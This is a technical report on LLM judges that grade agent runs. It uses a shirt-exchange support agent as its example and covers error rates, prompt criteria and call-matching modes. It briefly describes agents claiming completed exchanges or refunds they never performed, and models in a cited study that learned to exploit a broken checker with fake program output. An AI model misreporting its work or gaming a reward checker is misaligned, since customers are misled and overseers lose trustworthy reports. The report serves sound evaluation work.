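# Using an LLM as a judge to decide whether an agent completed its task: API calls, parameters, final state and known errors

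## What an LLM judge of agent runs decides

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or operating software. After the agent stops, laboratories and companies increasingly use a second LLM, called an LLM judge, to decide whether it completed the task. The judge reads the record of the run, compares it with what the task required, and answers pass or fail. They use these judges to score agents in benchmarks, to select or reward runs when training new agents, and to monitor agents that already serve customers.

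A shop's support agent might have three tools: find_user, get_order and exchange_item. A customer asks to exchange the shirt in order 4420 for a purple one in size S and to charge any difference to a gift card. The agent could do this in three steps.

| Step | API call | Parameters | Kind | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_user | email = the customer's address | read | account found, gift card on file |
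| 2 | get_order | order_id = 4420 | read | one blue shirt, size M, delivered |
| 3 | exchange_item | order_id = 4420, item = shirt, color = purple, size = S, payment = gift card | write | exchange accepted |

Each row is one API call (or tool call), a request to a named function. Its parameters are the values sent with the request, such as the order number. The first two calls are read calls, which only fetch information. The third is a write call, because it changes the shop's database. The trajectory, or run, is the full ordered record of the agent's messages, its calls and the replies. The final state is the environment's condition when the run ends. Here the database should show the right shirt exchanged for a purple one in size S, with the price difference on the gift card.

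The final state needs its own name because an agent's account of its work can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes a flight-booking agent that announces a booking at the end of its run, though success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The support agent can likewise write "your purple shirt is on its way" without having called exchange_item.

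### What goes in and what comes out

A judge usually compares the run with an expected outcome, which may be a reference list of calls, a target state, a reference answer or a list of requirements. OpenSearch's *Evaluations*, the documentation for an agent-testing tool, describes a typical setup. A test case supplies the prompt and the expected outcomes, the agent produces a trajectory, and the judge returns pass or fail, an accuracy score, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement. The run can depart from the expected path and still pass if it reaches the expected outcome through reasonable steps.

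Some judges get much less information. One prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, contains the instruction, the trajectory, a few general guidelines and a requirement to end with TRUE or FALSE. The judge must infer from the customer's request alone what a finished exchange looks like. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate a computer, the judge instead goes through the run step by step and decides which subgoals each step targets and whether it completes them.

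The judge's basic task is to decide whether the run completed its task, which is separate from how well the agent worked. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs of web agents, with separate questions about success, unwanted side effects and pointless repetition. A support agent that fetches order 4420 five times before it exchanges the shirt has still completed the task. If it also cancels another of the customer's orders, whether it completed the task depends on what the criteria count as part of it.

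### Five test environments

Much of the evidence on judges comes from a handful of test environments.

- tau2-bench simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, with a language model in the customer's role. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, score its tasks mainly by checks on databases and other conditions; the shop's agent has seven write tools and six read tools.
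- AppWorld offers simplified versions of nine everyday apps, among them mail, payments and music. *ProST* (2025), a study of agents built from small models, counts 750 tasks, each with handwritten assertions about the final state of the database.
- BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model makes the right function calls. In the version that Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, audited, code compares the structure of the calls and the state of a simulator with a reference.
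- WebArena sets 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, wrote programs that check the results. A later release, WebArena-Verified, has audited tasks and fully deterministic evaluators, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).
- LiveMCPBench gives an agent 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools on 70 servers, all reachable through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, leave the verdict to an LLM judge.

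### Who else could decide

Human review is still the standard against which researchers measure other ways of judging runs, but it is slow. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks, which took 89 hours, or about 10.8 minutes per run. At that pace, ten thousand runs would take 1,800 hours. Reviewers also sometimes disagree. In AgentRewardBench, a second annotator reviewed part of the runs and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases.

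The second option is a code check, a fixed program with no language model in it. For the shirt, it would look up order 4420 and test a few fields. It runs almost instantly and gives the same answer every time, but somebody has to write and debug a check for each task. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, give this work as the reason phone-agent benchmarks have moved towards judges. A fixed program can also be too strict. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and its check rejects a full sentence that ends in "Acadia National Park" because it accepts only the bare name. Across five web benchmarks, Lù and colleagues found that the official rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful.

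An LLM judge costs less than an expert's review and more than a database lookup. With the small model GPT-5-mini, the simplest judge that Wang and colleagues tested used about 3,500 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers bill) per run, and the most elaborate used 21,900. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) puts a single judge call at about four seconds, which is much faster than an expert's ten minutes but slower than a database lookup.

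An agent can complete a task correctly by more than one path. The support agent might fetch the order before it looks up the customer, or read the order twice, and still change the shirt's colour. A program that compares the run with a fixed list of calls would fail these runs. This is the usual argument for using an LLM judge, but it is only a weak argument against code, because code can inspect the result instead of the calls. Zhou and colleagues designed WebArena's programs to do this so that any valid path could pass.

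The better reason to use an LLM judge is that new tasks don't come with checks. A company that adds a tool may want to test its agent the next day, before anyone has written the assertions. ToolEval, an early judge of tool use, covered a collection of tasks far too large for handwritten checks. Some tasks also have no stable answer. LiveMCPBench includes questions about news and share prices, so its judge works from "key points", the subtasks that a successful run has to accomplish, which a language model can draft from the task itself. Correct free-text answers can also be worded in more ways than any pattern can match. Where none of this applies, code is the better choice. Anthropic recommends using deterministic checks where possible and LLM judges where necessary.

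### Two ways to be wrong

A judge can pass a run that did not complete its task (a false pass) or fail a run that did (a false fail). Suppose a judge reads 100 runs of the support agent, 50 of which completed their task.

| | Run completed the task | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says pass | 45 | 15 (false passes) | 60 |
| Judge says fail | 5 (false fails) | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

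Three rates describe this judge.

- Precision is the share of passed runs that really completed the task: 45 of 60, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of completed runs that the judge passes: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of failed runs that the judge fails: 35 of 50, or 70%.

The judge is right in 80 cases out of 100, a figure that hides how unevenly its errors fall.

Precision depends on the agent as well as on the judge. Give the same judge a much weaker agent that completes only 10 tasks in 100. With recall and specificity unchanged, it passes 9 of the 10 good runs and 27 of the 90 bad ones, and its precision drops to 25%. A precision figure from one agent therefore says little about the next. (Estimating any of these rates takes a sample of runs with trustworthy human labels.)

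In AgentRewardBench, the LLM judge with the highest precision, built on GPT-4o, missed far fewer successful runs than the rule-based checks but marked more failed runs as successful. The judge had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall, while the rule-based checks had 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall.

Most of the literature uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but papers differ in what they count as a positive. Wang and colleagues, like Lù and colleagues, count a successful run as the positive, so their false positive is a false pass. Work on fault detection often counts a faulty run as the positive instead. Advani, for example, looks for "false success", meaning runs in which the agent claims completion although the environment shows otherwise. When Advani reports a recall of 13% for the strongest judge, with one run in ten going to human review, the judge caught 13% of these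 faulty runs. A false positive here is a good run flagged as faulty, which is a false fail. False success also differs from a false pass, because the error is in the agent's claim rather than the evaluator's decision. The rest of this report uses "false pass" and "false fail", whatever terms a source uses.

### What each error costs

A benchmark turns verdicts into success rates, which people use to rank agents. The judge in the table would report a rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%. Leniency also varies from agent to agent, which can change the ranking in a way that overrating every agent by ten points would not. On WebArena, the experts in AgentRewardBench gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge overrated both, but Qwen2.5-VL by far more, and reversed their order by giving the GPT-4o agent 50.0% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 52.6%. The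 rule-based checks underrated both agents and also reversed their order.

A benchmark that ranks agents needs to guard against false failures as well as false passes. Wang and colleagues compared 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 phone-agent runs. A judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how faithfully the judge ranked agents. The correlation was 0.74 for recall alone and 0.00 for precision alone, which penalizes only false passes. The exact values may not carry over to other runs, because the judges' scores and their ranking fidelity were computed from the same runs.

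One way developers use verdicts in training is to keep only the runs that the judge passes and train a model to imitate them. A false fail then discards a good example, while a false pass trains the model to imitate a failed run. At 75% precision, a quarter of the training examples are failed runs. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure for this reason. None of the judges they tested reached 70%, and they considered all of them too unreliable for filtering.

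Developers may also use the verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The judge's mistakes can then affect what the model learns. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this by training small models to add and subtract decimals with a deliberately broken checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and became about as accurate as with an intact checker, but took longer to do so. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing imitation program output with arbitrary numbers in it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that 0.6% of the answers were then correct, against 85.6% with an intact checker. They conclude more broadly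 that random errors mostly slow learning down, while false passes that a model can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

Sums are very different from customer service, and there is less direct evidence on agents. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent with each of two judges that were both 88.8% accurate. The agent whose judge had 93.7% precision reached a best success rate of 42.6% on the easier tasks, and the one whose judge had 80.2% precision reached 39.9%. By the end of training the two were level on the full task set, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. Still, anyone who uses a judge to reward an agent should want to know its rates of false passes and false failures separately, and reports often omit them. *ParaAgent* (2026) trains agents to call tools in parallel and bases part of the reward on a judge that agreed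 with human labels on 81% to 89% of verdicts, depending on the criterion. These figures don't show how many of the disagreements were false passes.

In a live service, a false pass is also the worse error, because nobody looks at the run again. The customer closes the chat believing that a purple shirt is on its way, and the shop learns of the mistake weeks later, if at all. Advani makes this point about refunds that agents announce but never issue. After a crash or an open refusal, someone at least knows there is a problem. The judge also has less to check the run against than in a benchmark, because no one has prepared a target state for a new request.

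False fails in a live service take up staff time, and there are more of them when the agent succeeds more often. Suppose the agent completes 950 of 1,000 requests and the judge has the error rates from the table. The judge flags 130 runs as failures, but 95 of those runs succeeded. Reviewing all 130 at 10.8 minutes each takes about 23 hours. The judge also misses 15 of the 50 real failures.

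## Writing the judge's prompt and success criteria

A judge's prompt affects whether the judge leans towards false passes or false fails. The prompt has to specify what the judge compares the run with, what the run must have achieved, and how to treat a run that is only partly right. Published prompts differ considerably on these points, and their designers rarely test one wording against another.

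### A validation prompt, clause by clause

*CoEvolve* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) prints the full text of a judge prompt that involves most of these decisions. CoEvolve trains agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that a language model generates. The model explores the environment in areas where the agent has been doing badly, then turns what it finds into tasks, each with a query and a sequence of actions that should solve it. Before a task enters the training set, an agent attempts it with access to the proposed actions, and a judge decides whether the attempt worked.

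The judge gets six inputs. For the shirt exchange they might look like this.

| Input | Content for the shirt exchange |
|---|---|
| Task description | exchange an item in a delivered order |
| Query | the customer's message |
| Expected outcome | the right exchange_item call, or the changed order |
| Action modality | function calls (rather than, say, Python code) |
| Trajectory summary | a short account of the three calls |
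| Final observation | the last reply, "exchange accepted" |

The expected outcome matters most. Under that label, the prompt could give either an API call or a result, and the two can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the shop also had tools for returning an item and placing a new order, and the agent used those. The run looks wrong if the judge compares it with a reference call to exchange_item, but it may look fine if the judge compares it with the result the customer wanted.

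CoEvolve has no human-written solutions, so the reference presumably comes from the model that invented the task. The agent that tries out the task works from the same sequence of actions, so a mistake in that sequence can appear in both the reference and the run, and the two will agree. The judge has to check the run against the query to catch such a mistake. The judge also works from a summary of the trajectory, which may lack the deciding detail.

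The prompt then lists five criteria.

1. API matching: did the agent call the APIs that the task requires?
2. Parameter usage: did each call carry the right values, with none missing?
3. Logical flow: does each step follow sensibly from the one before, with no unexplained gaps?
4. Final result: did the run reach the expected outcome, "reasonably solve the task" and collect all the information it needed?
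5. Failed or skipped steps: did a critical error, a skipped step or invalid code keep the agent from actually carrying out the task?

Some of these criteria overlap. If the agent orders the shirt in size M instead of S, it fails on both parameters and the final result. Logical flow differs because an agent can take an odd route and still exchange the right shirt. The fifth criterion handles this better because an error counts only if it stopped the task. The word "reasonably" in the fourth is open to interpretation, so a lenient judge might accept a purple shirt in size M.

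A note at the end takes most of that room away. The judge must not pass a run if the agent never called the correct API, used incorrect parameters or did not achieve the result, "even if the intent seemed right". An agent that announces a purple shirt in size S and then only reads the order has shown the right intent and changed nothing. The note makes three of the criteria necessary conditions. It has no such rule for logical flow, so the judge must decide for itself whether a strange order of steps sinks a run. (The same note tells the judge to ignore connection timeouts and "no valid action" messages, which causes problems of its own.)

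The output is a line with true or false, followed by a short reason that refers to the criteria.

### What the verdict was for

Yang and colleagues used this verdict to decide which invented tasks for AppWorld and BFCL to admit to the training set, rather than to score agents. A false pass can therefore put a broken task into training, and a false fail can throw out a usable one. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the task is bad, since the agent may have made a mistake.

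This may be why the method also keeps a task when the execution fails but the environment returns a positive reward. It drops only tasks that fail on both counts.

When "or" joins two tests, an unsound task needs to pass only one of them to be accepted. Suppose the model invents 1,000 tasks, half of them sound. With the error rates from the earlier example, the judge passes 90% of the sound tasks and 30% of the unsound ones. The reward is positive for 90% of the sound tasks and 10% of the unsound ones, and the two tests err independently.

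| Rule for keeping a task | Sound tasks kept | Unsound tasks kept | Sound share of kept tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 450 | 150 | 75% |
| Reward is positive | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Either one | 495 | 185 | 73% |
| Both | 405 | 15 | 96% |

The "or" rule rejects only five sound tasks, but it accepts more unsound ones than either test alone. The increase is smaller if both tests tend to err on the same tasks, but the rule always accepts at least as many unsound tasks as the more lenient test. That may be acceptable for a pool of training tasks, but it would be a poor rule for scoring agents or choosing runs to imitate. The size of the effect in CoEvolve is unknown because Yang and colleagues do not explain how the environment computes a reward for a newly invented task, for which nobody has written assertions.

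They also report no accuracy for the judge, in the main text or the appendix. The closest evidence is an experiment that removed the validation step. Without it, the score of the trained agent, a Qwen3-4B model, fell from 63.0% to 58.5% on BFCL and from 35.7% to 27.4% on AppWorld. Filtering the tasks evidently helped, but this doesn't show that the judge was accurate, because even a filter that makes many mistakes can improve a pool with many unsound tasks. In the table above, for example, the "or" rule raises the share of sound tasks from 50% to 73%.

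### What to compare the run with

A judge's prompt can omit the expected outcome, as the general prompt that *AJ-Bench* uses for office software does. Such a prompt takes no work to adapt to a new task, but the judge has to resolve every ambiguity in the task instruction on its own.

This went wrong in one of the benchmark's file tasks, where the judge was also not given an expected outcome. The agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a separate folder, but it moved only one copy from each pair. The judge considered both readings of the instruction and accepted the agent's as "defensible and consistent", while the official check required both copies to be moved. One more sentence in the prompt could have settled which reading was correct.

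A judge without a reference can still check the agent's answer against the run. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give their judge the query, the final answer and the full chain of calls with the API responses. They took the prompt from an earlier project, ToolMVR. This setup can expose an agent that makes up an order status. It helps less when the agent looked up the wrong order, because the API response then supports the answer.

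Other designers supply a reference solution. In *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026), language models control a simulated robot arm, and judges compare the agent's actions with a reference sequence. A robot can put objects in a basket in any order, so the guidelines tell the judges to focus on the subtasks and the required parameter values, such as which object goes where. OpenSearch's reference, called a "Golden Path", covers the tools the agent should use, the expected reasoning steps and the content of the final response. The more detailed the path is, the more often the judge has to decide whether a departure from it matters.

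For tasks with live data, the right answer may change between the day someone writes the reference and the day of the test. To deal with this, *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) runs a second agent at the same time as the one under test. The second agent follows a validated plan, and the judge compares the two outputs. Revising the plans for 101 tasks took about 120 hours of expert work.

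These designs also differ in the answer the judge gives and in what then counts as a success.

| Design | Judge compares the run with | Judge's answer | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | a reference call or result | true or false | true (a positive reward also keeps the task) |
| *AJ-Bench*, general prompt | the instruction alone | TRUE or FALSE | TRUE |
| Gao and colleagues | the query and the API responses | Pass, Fail or Unsure | Pass |
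| Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues | a reference sequence of actions | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 in full, 1 by half |
| Yin and colleagues | a reference run made at the same time | 1 to 5 for the result, 1 to 5 for the trajectory | a result score of 5 |
| OpenSearch | a "Golden Path" | pass or fail, and accuracy from 0 to 100% | pass |

For the shirt, the best expected outcome describes the final state (item, colour, size and payment) and specifies what must not change. This description applies whichever route the agent takes. It should also stay the same for every run, whereas a rubric that a model writes anew for each run can vary.

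### All criteria or an average

Suppose the agent exchanges the shirt for a purple one in size M instead of S, and a judge scores the run from 0 to 1 on each of CoEvolve's five criteria.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| API matching | 1.0 | exchange_item is the right tool |
| Parameter usage | 0.8 | four of the five parameters are right |
| Logical flow | 1.0 | the agent read the order first |
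| Final result | 0.0 | the customer gets the wrong size |
| Failed or skipped steps | 1.0 | every call went through |
| Average | 0.76 | |

With a pass mark of 0.7, this run passes. Under the CoEvolve note it fails, because a parameter is wrong.

The more criteria an average includes, the less each failure tends to lower it. With ten equal criteria, a run can fail two and still score 0.8. Unequal weights can fix this for only a few criteria. A run that fails a single criterion with weight *w* scores 1 − *w*, so it falls below a pass mark *t* only if *w* is greater than 1 − *t*. With a pass mark of 0.7, the weight has to exceed 0.3, and since the weights add up to 1, at most three criteria can have one that large. The shirt exchange has five essential conditions: the order, the item, the colour, the size and the payment.

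The robot-arm study shows that a success rate based on average scores can be much higher than the share of tasks an agent finishes. The judges give 2 points if the agent solves all subtasks, 1 if it solves at least one and 0 if it solves none. Three models vote, and if all three disagree, the final score is the average of their scores. Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues report a success rate that equals the mean score divided by two in all but one row of the results. DeepSeek-R1-7B had a success rate of 21.3% when it controlled the arm by writing code, although it fully solved none of the 54 tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a success rate of 73.1% but fully solved only 25 tasks, or 46%.

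Yin and colleagues report the success rate separately from the average result score. GPT-5 fully solved 58.4% of their tasks and had an average result score of 73.0%. The trajectory score does not affect the success rate, so a clumsy run with the right result still counts as a success. Rankings by success rate and average result score are broadly similar, but models with close scores can swap places. With extended thinking switched on, Claude-4-Sonnet solved more tasks than Claude-4.1-Opus (43.6% against 41.6%) but had a lower average result score (60.4% against 61.9%).

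When a run must meet every criterion, each added criterion also gives the judge another chance to fail a correct run. If the judge wrongly rejects a satisfied criterion 3% of the time, and these errors are independent, a correct run passes all five criteria on a five-item list 86% of the time and all ten on a ten-item list 74% of the time. So the list should contain only what defines completion. Logical flow, speed and politeness can go into a separate quality score.

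Strict wording doesn't guarantee a strict judge either. Under the *AJ-Bench* prompt for file and database tasks, any unmet requirement means FAIL, including requirements on the exact output format and extra content. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 still passed between 42% and 70% of the failed runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. With the general prompt on office software, they passed between 11% and 39%, but the tasks are too different for this comparison to be evidence against strict rules.

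### The form of the answer

Unlike a binary verdict, a graded score can still show which of two agents got further when both fail every hard task. But each grade needs a definition, and the grade just below success needs the clearest one. The robot-arm judges have a definition for each of their three grades. OpenSearch describes its accuracy figure only as a performance score, so a user can't know what separates 70% from 80%.

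If only a 5 on a five-point scale counts as success, the success rate depends on how the judge separates 4s from 5s. Yin and colleagues compared their judge with human experts on 30 tasks and six models, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Kappa was above 0.85 for results and above 0.78 for trajectories. However, they used a weighted version in which a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts one-sixteenth as much as one between 1 and 5. A judge could therefore agree well with the experts on this measure and still differ from them fairly often on which runs succeeded.

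The order of the verdict and the reasons matters because a language model writes from left to right. In the CoEvolve format the verdict comes first, so the written reason can't affect it and may only justify it. The general prompt in *AJ-Bench* and the one that Gao and colleagues use both put the reasons first. The order probably matters less for models that think before answering. More thinking doesn't always improve the judgment, though. In *AJ-Bench*, GPT-5-mini, judging with tools, reached an F1 score of 72.4% at low reasoning effort, 76.0% at medium and 73.8% at high.

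If the judge writes its reasons first, the program that extracts the verdict after them can fail. In one AJ-Bench run, the agent was supposed to find a mathematics paper and rename it answer.html. It read 51 files and renamed none. The judge confirmed that answer.html did not exist and wrote that the agent had not created it, yet the recorded verdict was PASS. AJ-Bench suggests that the judge may have run out of tokens or that the software may have picked up an earlier piece of its output. Requiring the verdict in a fixed format on the last line makes this error less likely, and a missing verdict should count as a judge error, never as a pass.

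Some runs don't contain enough evidence for either verdict. Gao and colleagues let their judge answer "Unsure" for these, but score that answer 0, the same as a fail. They also use the prompt to produce rewards for training, where this scoring is sensible because it gives the agent no reward for claims the judge can't check. In a benchmark, it lowers the reported success rate. If a judge passes 50 runs out of 100, fails 30 and is unsure about 20, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 50% to 70%, even if every pass and fail is correct. It is better to report the unsure runs separately and have a person review them.

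The criteria for each verdict also need to be distinct. In this prompt, a run can pass if the agent corrected its initial errors, but it can fail if "API observations show execution errors". A run with one failed call and a successful retry meets both criteria. This overlap is awkward because the study trains agents to try out unfamiliar tools first, which produces errors. Adding "uncorrected" before "execution errors" would fix it.

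AJ-Bench's prompts for web research lose the distinction in another way. The judge has to sort each claim into supported, contradicted or not verifiable, but it must output only a 1 or a 0. A reader can't tell whether a 0 means that a claim was false or that the judge couldn't check it.

### A prompt for the shop's agent

The prompt below describes the final state, requires every criterion to be met and puts the evidence before the verdict. Its third criterion determines whether a change to another order counts against the run. Nobody has measured the prompt's error rates, so it is a starting point for testing.

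```
Decide whether a shop's support agent completed a customer's request.

REQUEST
Exchange the shirt in order 4420 for a purple one in size S.
Charge any price difference to the gift card.

EVIDENCE
All calls and replies, in order: {trajectory}
Shop records before the run: {records_before}
Shop records after the run: {records_after}
Treat the agent's own messages as claims, not as evidence.

CRITERIA
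1. Order 4420 shows the shirt exchanged for a purple one in size S.
2. Any price difference was charged or refunded only to the gift card.
3. No other item, order or account detail has changed.

RULES
Accept any tools and any order of calls that lead to this result.
Ignore extra read calls and errors that the agent corrected.
Give no credit for good intentions or a partly correct exchange.

OUTPUT
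For each criterion, name the call or record that decides it.
Then write MET, NOT MET or UNSURE.
On the last line, write one of these:
VERDICT: FAIL if any criterion is NOT MET
VERDICT: UNSURE if none is NOT MET but at least one is UNSURE
VERDICT: PASS if all three are MET
```

A program can work out the verdict from the three marks and compare it with the verdict in the last line. If the two disagree, or the last line is missing, the run goes back to the judge or to a person. A new task usually requires changing only the request, the records and the criteria in the prompt.

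## Matching API calls and their order

The prompt above accepts any calls that lead to the right result. Many ready-made testing tools instead compare the agent's calls with a reference list, which for the shirt exchange is find_user, get_order, exchange_item. Whether a run matches the list depends on how the tool treats missing, extra and reordered calls, as three runs show.

| Run | Calls | Result |
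|---|---|---|
| Repeat | find_user, get_order, get_order, exchange_item | right shirt exchanged |
| Shortcut | find_user, exchange_item | right shirt exchanged |
| Read-only | find_user, get_order, then the message "done" | nothing changed |

In the shortcut run, the agent took the order number and the item from the customer's message. Unless the shop requires agents to read an order before changing it, an evaluator should pass the repeat and shortcut runs and fail the read-only run.

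### The matching modes

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers four modes in its agentevals package for comparing a run's calls with a reference list. Strict mode requires the same calls in the same order, although the wording of the messages may differ. Unordered mode requires the same calls in any order. In superset mode, the run must contain every call on the list and may contain others. In subset mode, the run may contain only calls on the list, but it doesn't need all of them. By default, two calls match only if their parameters are also identical.

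Other libraries use similar names for different rules. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* describes an LLM judge that can call exact, in-order and any-order matching programs. The any-order program only checks that all expected calls are present, so it allows extra calls. It is close to LangChain's superset mode and looser than its unordered mode.

Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, the documentation of a third library, describes a check called ToolCorrectness that counts repeated calls, so if the list of expected calls contains "search" twice, the agent must call it twice. Extra calls fail the run unless the developer allows them. Another check, TrajectoryMatch, returns a score from 0 to 1. Its in-order mode finds the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both the run and the list, with gaps permitted. Precision *P* is the length of that series divided by the number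 of calls in the run, and recall *R* is its length divided by the number of calls on the list. The score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The any-order mode calculates F1 the same way from the calls that the run and the list share, regardless of order.

The table shows the results, assuming that all parameters match.

| Mode | Repeat | Shortcut | Read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence (all three libraries) | fail | fail | fail |
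| Same order, extras allowed (Strands in-order) | pass | fail | fail |
| All expected calls present (Strands any-order, LangChain superset) | pass | fail | fail |
| Same calls in any order (LangChain unordered) | depends on repeats | fail | fail |
| No calls beyond the list (LangChain subset) | depends on repeats | pass | pass |
| Same counts (Pydantic ToolCorrectness) | fail | fail | fail |
| Same counts or more (ToolCorrectness, extras allowed) | pass | fail | fail |
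| F1 score (Pydantic in-order and any-order) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| What a judge with the same list should answer | pass | pass | fail |

None of the modes classifies all three runs correctly. Most reject the shortcut run because of a lookup the agent didn't need. Subset mode passes the read-only run, and by definition it would also pass an agent that made no calls. It can detect unnecessary calls but can't show whether the agent completed the task.

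A different problem with the F1 score is that no pass mark can separate the shortcut run, which lacks a lookup, from the read-only run, which lacks the exchange itself. Each run contains two of the three expected calls and nothing else, so both have a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 score of 0.80.

LangChain's documentation does not specify how its modes count a repeated call, so two cells in the table are open. A second get_order is harmless, but a second exchange_item might charge the gift card twice, and every mode that permits extra calls would accept it. By default, Pydantic leaves out calls that ended in an error, so a failed call followed by a successful retry counts once.

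These checks also depend on complete logs. If the record of calls is missing, Pydantic's evaluators return a failing result with an explanation. They also can't detect calls to tools that run on a model provider's own servers, such as a built-in web search. A sudden run of failures may therefore be due to a logging problem.

### Giving the list to a judge

A judge can be more tolerant than these programs, but only if its prompt explains what the list is for. One sample rubric from Strands Agents gives 1.0 for the correct sequence, 0.5 for the right tools in the wrong order and 0.0 if a step is missing. Under that rubric, the shortcut run scores 0.0, the same as the read-only run. A program could apply the same matching rule with less compute.

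The prompt should instead present the list as one way to do the task. The judge can then pass the shortcut run after confirming that exchange_item went through for the right shirt. It fails the read-only run because no call could have changed the order. In an example of this tolerance on the Python package index (PyPI) page for LangChain's *AgentEvals*, the agent asks for the weather in "SF" where the reference has "San Francisco", and the judge accepts the difference.

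The judge needs more than the names of the tools to use this freedom well. A sample judge in Pydantic's documentation receives only the request, the final output and the tool names, so it can't distinguish an exchange for size M from one for size S. Documentation from Arize, which makes monitoring software, describes a judge that also receives the parameters, the definitions of the available tools and, optionally, a reference list.

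### When a call list is a fair criterion

Anthropic considers it too rigid to check for a fixed sequence of tool calls. Its example test for a refund agent requires three calls: verify_identity, process_refund with an amount of at most $100, and send_confirmation. This is compatible with its advice because the test doesn't prescribe an order, the agent is free to look up whatever it likes, and the company giving the refund would want all three calls in any correct run.

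Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, recommends outcome checks for complex tasks and allows strict checks for simple ones with one best solution. But a simple task can have several correct paths, as the shirt exchange does, and a complex one can include a required step.

A more useful test is whether the final state would reveal the mistake. Google's *Evals for WebMCP*, about websites that offer their functions to agents as tools, gives the example of an agent that calls checkout before addToCart. The T-shirt will be missing from the purchase, so checking the purchase is enough. But if the support agent exchanges the shirt before calling find_user to identify the customer, the database ends up exactly as it would after a correct run. Only the order of the calls shows that the agent changed an account before it knew who was asking.

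A rule about order is justified here, but a full reference sequence restricts the agent more than necessary. A sequence of three calls fixes the order of three pairs, and a sequence of ten calls fixes 45. The shop only requires find_user to come before exchange_item. A rule for that pair catches the violation and leaves everything else to the agent. The same approach suits one of PyPI's examples, in which an agent must look up company policy before it requests vacation time for an employee.

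A list of required calls is unfair if it includes only one of several acceptable routes. For example, it is unfair to require exchange_item if the shop would also accept a return and a new order.

### Required, forbidden and optional calls

Write calls deserve stricter treatment than read calls, and there is some evidence of how much more they matter. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied runs by three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. It compared the numbers of write and read calls in each run with those in a successful reference run, then estimated how each difference affected the odds of success. One mismatch in write calls cut the odds by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain, while one in read calls cut them by 1% to 19%.

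For Claude Sonnet 4 on the retail tasks, this means an 80% chance of success would fall to about 24% after one write mismatch, but only to about 78% after one read mismatch. Part of this gap arises because tau-bench scores runs by checking the database. The measure compares only totals, so a run that makes the right number of writes to the wrong orders has no mismatch. The result still supports a list that distinguishes between kinds of calls.

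| Kind of call | In the shirt exchange | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Required write | exchange_item for the shirt in order 4420 | exactly one successful call |
| Required check | find_user | at least once, before the first write |
| Forbidden write | cancelling an order, changing an address, any change to another order | never |
| Optional read | get_order and other lookups for this customer | any number, in any order |

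With these rules, the repeat and shortcut runs pass and the read-only run fails. If the shop requires agents to confirm that an item has arrived before they exchange it, get_order becomes a required check and the shortcut run fails too. The list then shows what the shop decided to require, whereas a reference sequence would only show how one person happened to solve the task.

Optional reads still need limits. An agent that opens another customer's account changes no data, but it may breach that customer's privacy. A developer who wants to discourage wasteful lookups can cap the number of calls and report whether the agent exceeded the cap separately from whether it completed the task.

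Write calls that aren't in any row are harder to handle. If every unlisted write fails the run, the agent that returns the shirt and places a new order also fails. If unlisted writes are allowed, the check misses any harmful write that nobody thought to forbid. A sensible compromise is to have code flag every unlisted write and have a judge or a person decide whether it was part of a valid solution. Code should do the flagging because judges sometimes pass runs that contain forbidden writes.

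Existing libraries cover part of this. Strands Agents' *Deterministic evaluators* include ToolCalled, which checks whether a named tool was called anywhere in the run. It would distinguish the read-only run from the other two, but it doesn't limit repeated calls or detect forbidden writes, both of which a short custom program can do.

### Logical flow

A judge can also check whether each step follows sensibly from what came before, as the third criterion in CoEvolve's prompt does, which call matching can't do. Suppose the customer doesn't mention an order number and the agent guesses 4420 correctly. Its exchange_item call is identical to the one on the list, but it had no basis for the number. The agent might also carry on as if the shirt had arrived when get_order shows that it hasn't.

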